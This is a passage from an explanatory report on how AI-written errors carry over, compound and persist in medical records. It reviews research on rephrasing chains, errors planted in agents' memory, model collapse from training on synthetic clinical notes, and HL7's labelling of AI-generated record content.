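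Accuracy also fell when Mohamed and colleagues asked models to repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles in English while keeping the full meaning. The decline was steadier than in the translation chains and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Chains that combined three models did worse than chains with one.

The losses did level off under certain settings. A model's temperature controls how random its word choices are. With the temperature almost at zero and French as the other language, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed constant. By then, the model was probably producing the same text each round. A stricter prompt also preserved more of the original.

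These settings would not remove an error that was already in the text. A tool that preserves 99% of statements will preserve false ones about as often as true ones, unless it has information that distinguishes them. In the simple model, such a tool adds few new errors but has a carry rate close to 1. A careless tool loses old errors faster, but only because it loses all statements faster, including true ones.

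Conditions in the chains are also harsher than in most medical documentation. After the first round, the models had no access to the original and received no new information. A tool that writes from the full record can return to the original notes, and new test results may contradict an old error. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and stronger models would presumably lose less in each round.

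### Errors that lead to further errors

An inherited error can also cause new ones. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed how this happens within a single answer in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then explained. When the first word was wrong, the explanation had to support it. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime and that it equalled 13 times 745, which is actually 9,685.

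Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about its false supporting claims in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could often have avoided these errors, but they made them with their earlier answer already in the context. Asking them to reason step by step before answering prevented many wrong answers, although a mistake early in the reasoning could still lead to others.

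Those models are long out of date. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined how the problem changes as models grow by having several sizes of the open model Qwen3 write long factual answers and checking each claim. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported. In a model with eight billion parameters, it made the next claim 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported.

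In Chakrabarti's figures, the larger model was more accurate than the smallest one after both supported and unsupported claims. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these rates by the ratios for how much an unsupported claim raised them gives about 80% and 50%. The ratio was higher for the larger model because its accuracy improved more after supported claims than after unsupported ones. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the figures show only that an unsupported claim raised the larger model's error rate by a larger factor.

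The same applies to the decline over the course of an answer. On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims rose from 63% to about 72% in the smallest model and from 11% to about 28% in the largest, which had 32 billion parameters. The relative increase was 14% in the smallest model and 153% in the largest, but the largest was still much better at the end.

False claims could also cluster because a model is weak on a certain topic. To account for this, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the pattern remained. He also ran an experiment in which a stronger model helped adjust the wording where the two models' word choices diverged. Making this adjustment only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This suggests that earlier errors cause some of the later ones, although the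 adjustment might also prevent errors unrelated to the previous claim.

Neither study used medical text, and both tracked errors within a single answer, not across documents. A similar process may still affect medical notes. In the London man's false entry, the program may have invented the drugs because it had already invented diseases that fit them, but nobody can check this without the program's source document and settings.

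The simple model can include this effect. If each inherited error causes $g$ new ones on average, errors settle at

$$E^{*} = \frac{n}{1-c-g}$$

as long as $c+g$ is below 1. With 0.3 new errors per note, a carry rate of 0.25 and $g = 0.05$, the level rises only from 0.40 to 0.43. With a carry rate of 0.9, it doubles from 3 to 6, and at $g = 0.1$ errors grow without limit. A weak tendency to build on earlier mistakes is therefore nearly harmless in a record that sheds errors quickly and serious in one that does not. Nobody has measured $g$ for medical notes. It is probably above zero, given how often a single false statement led models to wrong answers in the tests with medical questions.

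### Errors in the memory of AI agents

The closest experimental parallel to a medical record is the memory of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. The agent stores notes about what happened, updates them and rereads them later. Researchers can plant an error in these notes and track it, which would be unethical in a patient's live record.

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, planted errors in the memory of an assistant that held long conversations about text and images. For each test, they chose a question that the assistant could answer correctly. They then changed its notes so that the fact it needed was missing or wrong, let the conversation continue, and asked the question at the end. For comparison, they repeated the conversation after only reordering the sentences in the same notes.

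Of 133 distortions, 80% were still in memory at the end. After a distortion, the assistant answered 45% of the questions wrongly, compared with 2% after the harmless edit. Of 130 omissions, 65% remained, and the share of wrong answers rose from 3% to 28%. The other errors disappeared when later updates restored the correct fact. In 97% of the wrong answers after a distortion, the assistant quoted the altered note as evidence, so these answers usually looked well supported.

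Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other note or image contained the correct fact, but by only 10 points when other evidence still supported the right answer. In 12 cases, the researchers wrote a false description of an image but left the image attached to the note. By the end, only two of these notes still led the model to the wrong fact, probably because it could look at the image again. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the general pattern that errors fade when primary evidence remains available.

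The experiment planted one error at a time. A medical record may repeat the same false diagnosis in a letter, a problem list and three notes. Fewer true statements would then conflict with the error, so it might last longer than the planted errors did.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that learn from their own past work. One of their three agents answered questions about hospital data by writing small programs that searched MIMIC-III, the database Liu and colleagues used. For each of 2,392 questions, it looked up the four most similar questions in its memory and used their stored solutions as examples.

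The agent answered 16.9% of the questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 examples. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it stored every solution it produced, right or wrong. Accuracy rose to 31.4% when another language model decided which solutions to keep, and to 38.9% when the agent stored only solutions that matched the known correct answer. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, so the differences between the scores matter more than how low they are.

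These effects varied in the other two agents. One planned routes for self-driving cars, and it succeeded less often when a language model selected what to store (37.0%) than when nothing was added to its memory (40.5%). Only the strict check against correct answers helped, raising success to 50.9%. The third agent classified attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy stayed between 60% and 63% whatever it stored.

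To test whether errors were building up, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent again with its stored solutions replaced by correct ones. The gap between the two runs widened over time when the agent stored everything or let a language model choose what to store, and narrowed when it used the strict check. Whether errors accumulated or faded therefore depended on what the agent allowed into memory. Hospitals, however, rarely have an answer key to check new notes against, and the agent's memory contained methods for answering questions rather than facts about patients.

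Deleting a faulty entry may not be enough either, because its effects can remain in other entries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this could happen. An agent stores a mistaken rule and follows it, leaving a log of actions based on that rule. When the agent later draws lessons from the log, it arrives at the same rule again, even if somebody has deleted the original.

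In one study, agents did simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments over ten rounds. In one comparison, the agents wrote rules from their logs and either kept them for later tasks or discarded them after use. Discarding the rules gave better results in all four settings. The gain ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points and was largest for the weaker model on household tasks, where success was 54.7% with discarded rules and 26.7% with stored ones.

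This is good evidence that storing rules did harm, but it doesn't prove that mistaken rules reproduced themselves. Wang and colleagues looked for that by flagging rules whose use was associated with lower success. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were flagged more often if their history included a flagged rule, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. They call this association descriptive, since difficult tasks could produce a series of apparently bad rules. In a small direct test with 30 other tasks, deliberately wrong rules lowered success only from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one task.

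An error deleted from a medical record could return through the entries it led to, though nobody appears to have tested this. A doctor who deletes a false diagnosis of diabetes may leave behind the blood sugar tests, the eye screening and perhaps a prescription that followed from it. A model that reads these later could reasonably infer that the patient has diabetes and write the diagnosis back into the record.

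### Why real records are harder to predict

No published study appears to have followed AI-written errors through real patient records over many rounds. After their hospital experiment, Liu and colleagues listed a simulation of several rounds as future work. The results on repeated evidence, translation chains and models' own mistakes come from outside medicine. So do the results on agent memory, except for the questions about hospital data.

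The Portland intensive-care study offers one hint from human copying, since longer stays did not bring more errors per note. A low carry rate would produce this pattern, because errors would level off by the third note. But the study looked only at daily notes from a ward where doctors constantly receive new results and a wrong oxygen reading does not last long.

Other errors, such as a false entry about a past illness, an old operation or an allergy, can stay in the record because no routine measurement contradicts them. The misread "PE" stayed in the record for nearly ten years, and the man's supposed hysterectomy stayed in his for several. A single carry rate cannot describe both these errors and the ones that routine measurements contradict.

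Ignoring this difference can lead to a serious underestimate. Suppose again that each note adds 0.3 errors. Nine tenths of them concern passing matters and have a carry rate of 0.25, while the remaining tenth concern the patient's history and have a carry rate of 0.98. The average carry rate of a new error is then about 0.32, which would suggest a final level of 0.44 errors per note. Calculating the two groups separately gives a very different answer:

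$$\frac{0.27}{1-0.25}+\frac{0.03}{1-0.98} = 0.36+1.50 = 1.86$$

In this example, long-lived errors make up one in ten new errors but about 80% of the errors eventually in the record. A study that measured only how many errors survive a single round would miss most of the problem. A study that ended when the patient left hospital would too, because the number of long-lived errors reaches only 18% of its final level after ten notes and 87% after a hundred.

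## What happens when models are trained on AI-written records?

A model trained on AI-written records mostly learns errors that recur across many patients, such as the routine omission of a rare finding. More rare findings can be lost if each new model learns from the output of the last. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A model loses information about rare events in early collapse, and by late collapse its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

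### How rare findings disappear

Chance alone can remove a rare finding. Suppose that it appears in one of every 1,000 radiology reports, and that a model learns this frequency perfectly. The model then writes 1,000 reports to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the finding is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If none of the first model's reports include the finding, the second model isn't trained on it and cannot reproduce it. If the finding survives, the second model learns its new frequency and writes another 1,000 reports, which may also omit it. After four generations, there is about a 69% chance that the finding has disappeared. A finding that started in 200 of the 1,000 reports would almost certainly still be there.

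Of 100 different findings this rare, about 69 would be gone after four generations. The others would on average be about three times as common as they should be, because chance can also raise a frequency. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this continues long enough, only one kind of report remains. The rare finding has a 0.1% chance of being the one that remains, equal to its original share.

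Larger training sets slow this process, but they don't prevent losses that come from how a model chooses its words. Developers often set a model's temperature below 1 to make its choices less random. If a report depends on a choice between a rare finding with probability $p$ and a normal result, a temperature of $T$ changes the probability of the rare finding to

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

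When a model samples text at a temperature of 0.7, a finding that belongs in 1% of reports appears in only 0.14% of them. If the next model learns that frequency and samples at the same temperature, the finding appears in fewer than one report in 10,000. Some tools instead search for the single most probable text. A model that assigns a 30% chance to a small pneumothorax (air leak) on a scan may then write "no pneumothorax" every time.

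A model can also be too simple to represent the data, or its training procedure can introduce a bias. Either problem can make the model produce things that were never in the data. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model over several generations, each time on the previous generation's version of Wikipedia text. The output became more predictable overall, but later generations also wrote some passages that the first model would never have produced. The degradation was minor when each round of training included a random 10% of the original data.

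### An experiment with medical records

He, Xiang and colleagues tested this process on medical data. Their sources included 216,307 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital, 790 notes from several specialties and 1,000 glaucoma records from a hospital in Beijing. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the X-ray reports, and Qwen3-8B, a much newer model with eight billion parameters, to write the glaucoma records.

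The first model was trained on real records and then generated a synthetic set. Each later model was trained only on the synthetic records from the model before it, and this continued for four generations. Every model started from the publicly released version of GPT-2 or Qwen3-8B, not from the previous model, so damage could carry over only through the synthetic text. No clinician corrected that text between generations.

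As models retrained on their own clinical text, the number of different medical terms they used fell from 656 to 222. Their perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and its formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words or word pieces in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A perplexity of 17 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words. By the time perplexity reached 787, the model could barely predict the text of real clinical notes.

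The models predicted their own writing very well but real reports poorly. In a smaller run with 5,000 reports per generation, perplexity (lower is better) reached 211.5 on real reports but was only 1.08 on synthetic ones. A developer who tested one of these models on recent AI-written reports would have seen an excellent score.

### False reassurance from real X-rays

A model that invents reports from nothing is a poor stand-in for a tool that describes an actual patient, so He and colleagues also trained a model that wrote reports from 9,781 real chest X-rays. Every generation of the model used the same images, and only the reports became synthetic.

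Its reports still converged. The share that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9% after four generations, or about 90 different reports for every 10,000 scans. The vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94. Average sensitivity for five important findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, fell from about 80% to 8%.

The rate of false reassurance, in which a report stated "no acute findings" although the patient had a serious abnormality, tripled from 13.3% to 40.3%. These figures are probably shares of all reports. About 95% of the last generation's reports were normal, so the rate among seriously ill patients would have been much higher than 40%. Invented findings stayed at around 20%, so the growing danger came from omissions.

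The results for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) are harder to interpret. The model's measured ability to detect it fell from 82% to 30%, yet the share of images in which the model reported it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. If nearly all the reports are normal, nearly all of them can't also diagnose a collapsed lung. The program that counted diagnoses may have counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax" as positive findings, although He and colleagues interpret the rise as hallucination.

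Some of the speed of the collapse probably comes from the settings used to generate text. The X-ray model searched for the most probable report, and the text models used temperatures of 0.7 or 0.8 and excluded improbable words. The experiment is still relevant, because real documentation tools may use similar settings to avoid random wording in medical notes. But synthetic data alone can't explain the results.

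### What physicians had to rewrite

Four models each wrote discharge texts for the same 25 patients. The first model was trained on real summaries and the other three on synthetic ones. Two physicians, who did not know which model had written each text, edited all 100 until they considered them safe and acceptable.

The physicians changed 56.8% of the first model's text, 65.4% of the second's, and an average of 87.6% of the last two models'. They kept less than 22% of the text from those two. He and colleagues conclude that the drafts were clinically useless after two rounds of training on synthetic text.

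The first model, a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, was tiny by current standards and already poor, since physicians had to change more than half of its work. A modern model would write much better drafts at the start and might lose quality more slowly, so the deterioration between generations is more informative than the final figure.

Synthetic X-ray images also deteriorated, and the share that appeared to show women fell from 47% to 31% after four generations. Common conditions such as an enlarged heart remained, but pneumonia became much rarer. A diagnostic model trained on such images could become less accurate for women even if no one changed how it handles them.

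### Three remedies

He and colleagues tested three ways of preventing the decline: mixing real reports into each generation's training set, increasing the amount of synthetic text, and selecting the reports by quality before mixing them. The table shows perplexity on real reports after four generations. Lower perplexity is better, and the first model's was about 5.4.

| Training reports in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
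|---|---|
| Synthetic only, 5,000 reports | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with selection by quality | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

More synthetic text made the result worse. A larger sample is less likely to miss a rare finding by chance, but it also gives the next model more examples of the previous model's errors.

Even 25% real reports prevented most of the rise in perplexity, but they did much less for variety. With a random 25% of real reports, the last generation used only 43 different words in the reports it wrote, fewer than the 62 it used with no real data. Selection by quality raised the number to 93, but the first model had used thousands. The model could still predict real reports fairly well, although the reports it wrote had become formulaic.

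The selection method kept synthetic reports that closely resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports, so that rare cases were less likely to be lost. In the image experiments, using this method made 25% real data almost as effective as 50% without it. He et al. found substantial protection only when real data made up at least 50% to 75% of the training set, and results were most consistent at 75%. They do not claim that this threshold applies elsewhere.

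### Would old human notes prevent collapse?

The main objection to these experiments is that hospitals don't delete their archives. A developer who trains a model in 2030 will still have notes from 2010, along with new notes that clinicians have edited. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most alarming predictions of model collapse depend on the unrealistic assumption that each generation's data entirely replaces the last.

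In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on simple children's stories in two ways. In one, each model learned only from its predecessor's stories. In the other, it learned from the original stories plus everything earlier models had written. Errors on held-out stories grew when data were replaced, but stayed the same or fell when data accumulated. Models that generated molecular structures showed a similar difference.

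A simple linear model shows why accumulation helps. If synthetic data replace the old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after $n$ generations the error is $n$ times as large as at the start. If all the data accumulate, each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total, and the error that generation $i$ adds shrinks in proportion to $1/i^2$. The total can then never exceed

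$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{16}+\cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the original error, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) draws the practical conclusion that even a "naive experimenter" can avoid collapse by training on all the data accumulated so far.

Fresh human notes help further. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a model that estimates the average and spread of data but cannot distinguish real examples from synthetic ones, as is also the case with a contaminated medical archive. They proved that the estimates eventually become correct if a fixed share, however small, of each new batch is real.

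The average can take a long time to improve. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, it improves as quickly with more data as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above half, progress slows. Doubling the data normally halves the squared error, but in this setting, halving it takes about four times as much data when 75% of each batch is synthetic and about 32 times as much when 90% is.

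These results largely counter the prediction that medical models will become useless. The synthetic-only experiments by He et al. are best read as a worst case, and the researchers say that contamination may be more gradual in practice. Their mixed experiments are closer to reality, but they also replaced old synthetic reports instead of letting all the data accumulate.

### What accumulation does not protect

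A model can avoid collapse as measured by average error and still lose rare cases. If a finding occurs in one of 1,000 reports and the model misses it every time, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues identified eight different definitions of model collapse in the literature, several based on average error. They reject predictions of catastrophic collapse but regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

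For example, Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models, trained on photographs of faces, still produced both men and women when data accumulated, but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. The children's stories were a weak test of this problem, because an AI model had written the "real" stories too, in deliberately simple language.

Counting diagnoses may not reveal the loss either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image model on pictures of clothing, adding some fresh real images in each round and randomly altering some of the synthetic ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A medical model could similarly keep mentioning pneumonia at the right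 rate while its descriptions became less like real cases.

The reassuring proofs also assume that a model reproduces what it has learned without a consistent bias. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) considers synthetic data that differ systematically from real data and concludes that some loss generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible because they use different assumptions and definitions of collapse. AI scribes probably fit the assumption of systematic differences better, since they make the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly.

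A small calculation shows how much a recurring omission could matter. Suppose that a share $r$ of each training set consists of fresh human notes, and that models leave out a share $b$ of the mentions of a rare finding that they would otherwise have written. Let $F$ be the finding's frequency in the training notes, as a fraction of its true frequency. In the long run,

$$F = r+(1-r)(1-b)F, \quad\text{so}\quad F=\frac{r}{1-(1-r)(1-b)}$$

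With an omission rate of 20%, the finding settles at 62.5% of its true frequency when 25% of the notes are human-written, and at about 94% when 75% are. The finding never disappears, so this isn't collapse in the strict sense, but the model learns that a disease is rarer than it is. The 20% omission rate is invented for the example, because nobody has measured the real rate for current tools over repeated training.

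Clinicians' corrections would reduce the loss. If clinicians restored a third of the missing mentions, close to the share of errors that physicians caught in the drafted-message experiment, the finding would settle at 71% instead of 62.5%. They would probably restore fewer, because omissions are harder to notice than false statements. An AI draft signed by a clinician is therefore not equivalent to a human-written note as training data.

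Scribes have another advantage over the models in most of these experiments, because their input comes from a real patient. If the patient describes an unusual symptom, the scribe is more likely to record it, even if that symptom was rare in training. But the X-ray experiment shows that a model trained only on synthetic reports can write an unfaithful report even from real input. Nobody has shown how well real input protects a current scribe trained on a mixture of real and synthetic records.

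Old notes also become less useful as medicine changes. An archive from 2015, for example, contains no descriptions of Covid-19. If a disease or drug appears after most clinicians have adopted AI drafting, there may never be a large collection of notes about it that humans wrote without AI.

### Millions of rephrased notes

A much larger experiment examined what one round of AI rewriting removes from training data. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three open models with seven or eight billion parameters rewrite 4.6 million hospital notes. They then trained separate prediction programs on the original and rewritten notes, and tested each program on the same kind of notes it was trained on.

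The rewritten notes worked about as well as the originals for three broad tasks: predicting whether a patient would die in hospital, whether they would return within 30 days, and which payment group the stay belonged to. The score fell by 4% to 10% on a fourth task, which required choosing from about 8,000 diagnosis and procedure codes.

The rewritten notes kept the patient's general condition but lost details that coders needed. In a smaller check, another AI model compared individual facts in the original and rewritten notes. The originals supported about 90% of the facts in the notes rewritten by Llama, one of the three models, but those notes preserved only 59% of the original facts, and 31% for notes longer than 2,000 words. A developer who checked only whether the statements in these notes were true would have missed most of the damage.

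Rewriting the notes in pieces of about 150 words recovered much of the detail. Llama then preserved 79% of the facts, but the share of its statements supported by the original fell to 87%. Some of its statements were guesses about context that was in another piece. A hospital could face the same trade-off if it split long records to help a summarising tool.

Liu and colleagues also had the models rewrite their own output five times. Predictions of readmission stayed stable, while coding gradually got worse, sometimes by a large margin. The models doing the rewriting stayed the same throughout, and only the prediction programs were trained on the new notes. The experiment therefore shows how repeated rewriting degrades training data, but it did not test the full feedback loop that He and colleagues studied.

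Synthetic notes were useful when they supplemented real ones. Mistral, another of the three models, rewrote notes in pieces, and the researchers added these to the original training set for coding. They then tested the trained model on human-written notes. For 391 codes that each appeared only ten times in the data, the score rose from 0.036 to 0.104 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was still very low, but the increase shows that AI-written text can help a model learn about rare conditions. In this case the researchers knew which notes were synthetic, had kept all the originals, and could check that the additions helped.

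### Clinical model autophagy

Some warnings go beyond the experimental evidence. In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) uses the title phrase to describe a medical AI system that gradually consumes its own output and loses diagnostic accuracy. Shih argues that language models favour common wording, that AI-written notes enter hospital databases, and that later models trained on these databases will come to describe unusual diseases as normal.

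Shih gives the example of a future model that correctly reports a spot with very high metabolic activity on a cancer scan, but misinterprets it as normal activity instead of a growing tumour. The accurate measurement makes the false interpretation more convincing, and a busy doctor might not question it.

Shih states that this is a thought experiment and that nobody has observed such a sequence at scale. The false reassurance in the X-ray experiment makes part of it plausible, but that experiment did not test whether a model would keep a correct number and misinterpret it. Shih also writes that training on AI-generated data "inevitably" leads to collapse, which is too strong given the results on accumulating data. The proposals that follow, including watermarks and protected archives of human notes, could still be worthwhile if the loss is only partial.

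### Are medical models learning from recent notes?

Microsoft trained its AI scribe, DAX Copilot, on more than 10 million medical encounters, according to a product page cited in *The new narrative medicine*. It is unclear from that figure when the encounters took place or whether AI had drafted any of the notes. If Microsoft used only human-written notes, the tool would be outside the feedback loop, however large the dataset.

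Smaller organisations also train models on their own records. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* describes a custom model that KidsAbility, a Canadian provider of children's therapy, developed from its own anonymised notes. The model sometimes produced irrelevant stock text or hallucinations, and clinicians had to edit every draft before it entered the record. If KidsAbility later retrained the model on those edited notes, the model would be learning partly from its own output, but the study does not report that KidsAbility did this.

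No published evidence appears to show that a medical model in current use has become worse by learning from AI-written records. Adoption figures suggest that most training data would still be written by humans. In the Spanish outpatient clinics, clinicians used the scribe in about 31% of consultations in December 2025, so roughly 69% of that month's notes would have been human-written, close to the 75% human-written mixture that worked best for He and colleagues.

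The proportion of AI-drafted notes in the training data could change quickly, depending on which years a developer chooses. Suppose a hospital has ten years of human-written notes, then uses AI to draft every new one, with the same number of notes each year. After five years, AI would have drafted a third of the archive. But a developer who used only the latest three years, to keep up with new drugs and guidelines, would be training entirely on AI-drafted notes.

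## Can a record show which parts a machine wrote?

A developer who wants to leave AI-drafted notes out of a training set needs to identify them. A doctor or a model reading one patient's record may need to identify individual AI-written sentences. Some record software already collects part of the information needed to do this.

### What the software logs

Epic, the record software in the Portland intensive-care unit, assigns every character in a note to one of twelve source categories. Grattan and colleagues combined these into three: copied, templated (inserted by an automatic function) and direct (typed or dictated). The reviewer could also see whether a copied passage came from another author. Such passages appeared in 46% of the notes.

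These three categories describe how text entered a note, not who composed it. The study's notes date from 2017 to 2022, so it doesn't show how the log classifies the output of today's AI scribes. An AI draft could plausibly count as template text if the scribe fills in a section automatically, copied text if a doctor pastes it, or direct text if a doctor retypes it. Epic is well placed to track AI text separately, since it now sells its own note-drafting tool, as Healthcare Dive reports.

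The boundary between machine-written and human-written text is clearest when the draft arrives. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a setup at Stanford Health Care in which text from Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot, went into four sections of the Epic note: the history, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Another section documented that the clinician had informed the patient and reviewed the draft.

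Once the doctor starts editing, it is harder to tell which text the machine wrote. According to Microsoft's *Keep your DAX Copilot note summaries in sync with Epic*, changing one of these sections inside Epic breaks its link to DAX Copilot, and the changes do not transfer back. To find out what the doctor had changed, someone would have to compare the Epic and DAX Copilot versions.

Most signed notes probably mix AI and human text. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, the median AI draft had 168 words. Doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted none.

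A simpler log records only whether the author used AI for a note. The US emergency network in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* recorded this, and 9.4% of its AI-assisted notes contained copied text, compared with 18.3% of the others. This is early evidence that scribes may reduce copying, but clinicians chose when to use the scribe and may have chosen visits that needed less copying anyway. A yes-or-no log also cannot distinguish a note with one AI-written sentence from a note that AI wrote entirely.

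### A label and a provenance entry

Information about origin is more useful if it stays attached when the data is sent to other organisations. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, is developing a way to do this called *AI Transparency on FHIR*. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a common format that divides a record into separate items, such as a laboratory result or a care plan. HL7's method adds a short label to these items and, optionally, a detailed provenance entry.

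The label is the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). A system that follows the standard must add it to an item's metadata (the background information attached to the item) whenever AI has produced or changed any part of it. The label is always in the same place, so a program can check for it directly. It doesn't show how much of the item came from AI, or whether a clinician reviewed it.

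A system can also optionally label individual fields. Each field that AI produced or changed then has its own AIAST label, and a second code in the metadata indicates that field labels are present.

The provenance entry is a separate item that points to the AI output. It can identify the model and its version, the time of use, the instructions and patient data the model received, and the person who checked the result. It can also link to a model card, a document describing the model, including who built it and what data it was trained on.

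Nothing in an item indicates whether it has a provenance entry. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a member of the project, suggests using the label as a cue to search for one. Entries are optional, so a missing entry doesn't mean that AI was uninvolved.

Where entries exist, a hospital can search for everything produced by a model found to be faulty, or for every AI output that used a source document found to be false. In the London case, the second kind of search could have found any AI summary that drew on Annie's false entry. HL7 stresses that the results would be items to review, not proven errors.

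### One diagnosis, from draft to signature

In one of HL7's sample reports, only the conclusion and diagnosis code have AIAST labels. A similar invented case shows what happens when a clinician edits the text.

Suppose a laboratory finds the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in a patient's blood. An AI tool reads the result and the recent notes, selects a diagnosis code, and drafts the conclusion "*Staphylococcus aureus* bloodstream infection, probably from the intravenous line". The doctor examines the line, sees no sign of infection, changes the second half of the conclusion to "source unclear", and signs the report.

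| Part of the standard | Required? | What it records here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the report | Yes | AI was involved | Which parts came from AI, and whether anyone checked them |
| Labels on fields | No | AI was involved in the conclusion and the code, but not in the laboratory findings | Which half of the conclusion the doctor rewrote |
| Provenance entry | No | The model, its instructions, the laboratory result, the notes it read, and the doctor who reviewed its work | How carefully the doctor checked |

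The label stays after the doctor signs, because AI still influenced the report. A later program that avoids AI content could discard the conclusion and keep the laboratory findings, but it would also lose the doctor's own correction, "source unclear".

To show exactly what the doctor changed, the system would also need to save the AI draft, which it may not do. In one HL7 scenario, the software keeps the clinician's AI-assisted final report but not the AI analysis that informed it.

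### How far the standard has got

In late November 2026, HL7's working version was marked for trial use and still carried the notice "not an authorized publication". The main change since the draft HL7 put to a vote in January is that the label has become compulsory. An earlier HL7 draft left it optional because labels "may have adverse effects" in some unspecified cases.

The clearest evidence of real use comes from Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), an account of an August meeting. Malte Sussdorff, an engineer, described a system running in two German practices with about ten doctors. It transcribes speech and disguises the patient's identity before a language model proposes entries for the record. If the doctor approves one, the system saves it with a provenance entry. Sussdorff was also building an "AI assisted" marker that doctors could click for details.

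At the time of the meeting, his system did not yet add the AIAST label, so it would not have met the later requirement. The account gives no data on whether doctors looked at the provenance entries or caught more errors because of them.

The standard also relies on the system that produces an item to report AI involvement honestly and completely. HL7 does not include detecting undeclared AI use in the standard's scope. If a doctor pastes in a paragraph from an outside chatbot, the record software may have no data showing that AI wrote it. The standard does not yet cover HL7's older data formats, so a label could disappear when a hospital converts an item into one of them.

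Even a visible label may not be enough. Annie's false entry had one, but it didn't stop a staff member from saving the entry.

### AI-written, AI-suggested and AI-assisted

*AI use Transparency in Healthcare* distinguishes three degrees of AI involvement. Data are AI-written if a model created them entirely, AI-suggested if a model proposed them and a person approved them, and AI-assisted if a person was the main author and a model helped. A summary that software writes and files automatically is AI-written. A diagnosis code that a doctor accepts from a model's list of proposals is AI-suggested, and a doctor's own letter is AI-assisted if a model corrected its grammar.

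A reader might reasonably trust the letter more than the unreviewed summary, but both would have the same AIAST label. HL7 tried more specific codes and then removed them, so a reader has to look for these distinctions in the provenance entry.

It also matters whether AI supplied the wording or the claim itself. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), a study of how well models identify authorship, treats who came up with the ideas and who wrote the prose as separate questions. When an AI scribe accurately records a doctor's diagnosis, the idea is human and only the prose is the AI's. The reverse happens when a doctor reads "pulmonary embolism" in an AI summary and types "history of PE".

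The doctor's version is more dangerous if the summary was wrong. The character log would record the words as direct text, and the software would probably not add an AIAST label, because it cannot detect what persuaded the doctor. The false history would then appear under the doctor's name, without any label it had in the summary.

### Edits, pastes and chains of tools

Small edits can change who is responsible for a claim. Suppose an AI scribe writes "evidence of nerve damage" and the doctor adds "no" at the start. The doctor typed only three of the 27 characters, counting spaces, but reversed the meaning. A character log would attribute about 89% of the phrase to AI, while a field label would show only that AI was involved.

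A doctor who copies a sentence into a new note may lose the AIAST label, because the label is in the metadata, not in the words. Software could transfer the label automatically. Epic can trace copied text to another author, which suggests that this is feasible within one system, but it would be harder if the doctor pasted the sentence through a separate program.

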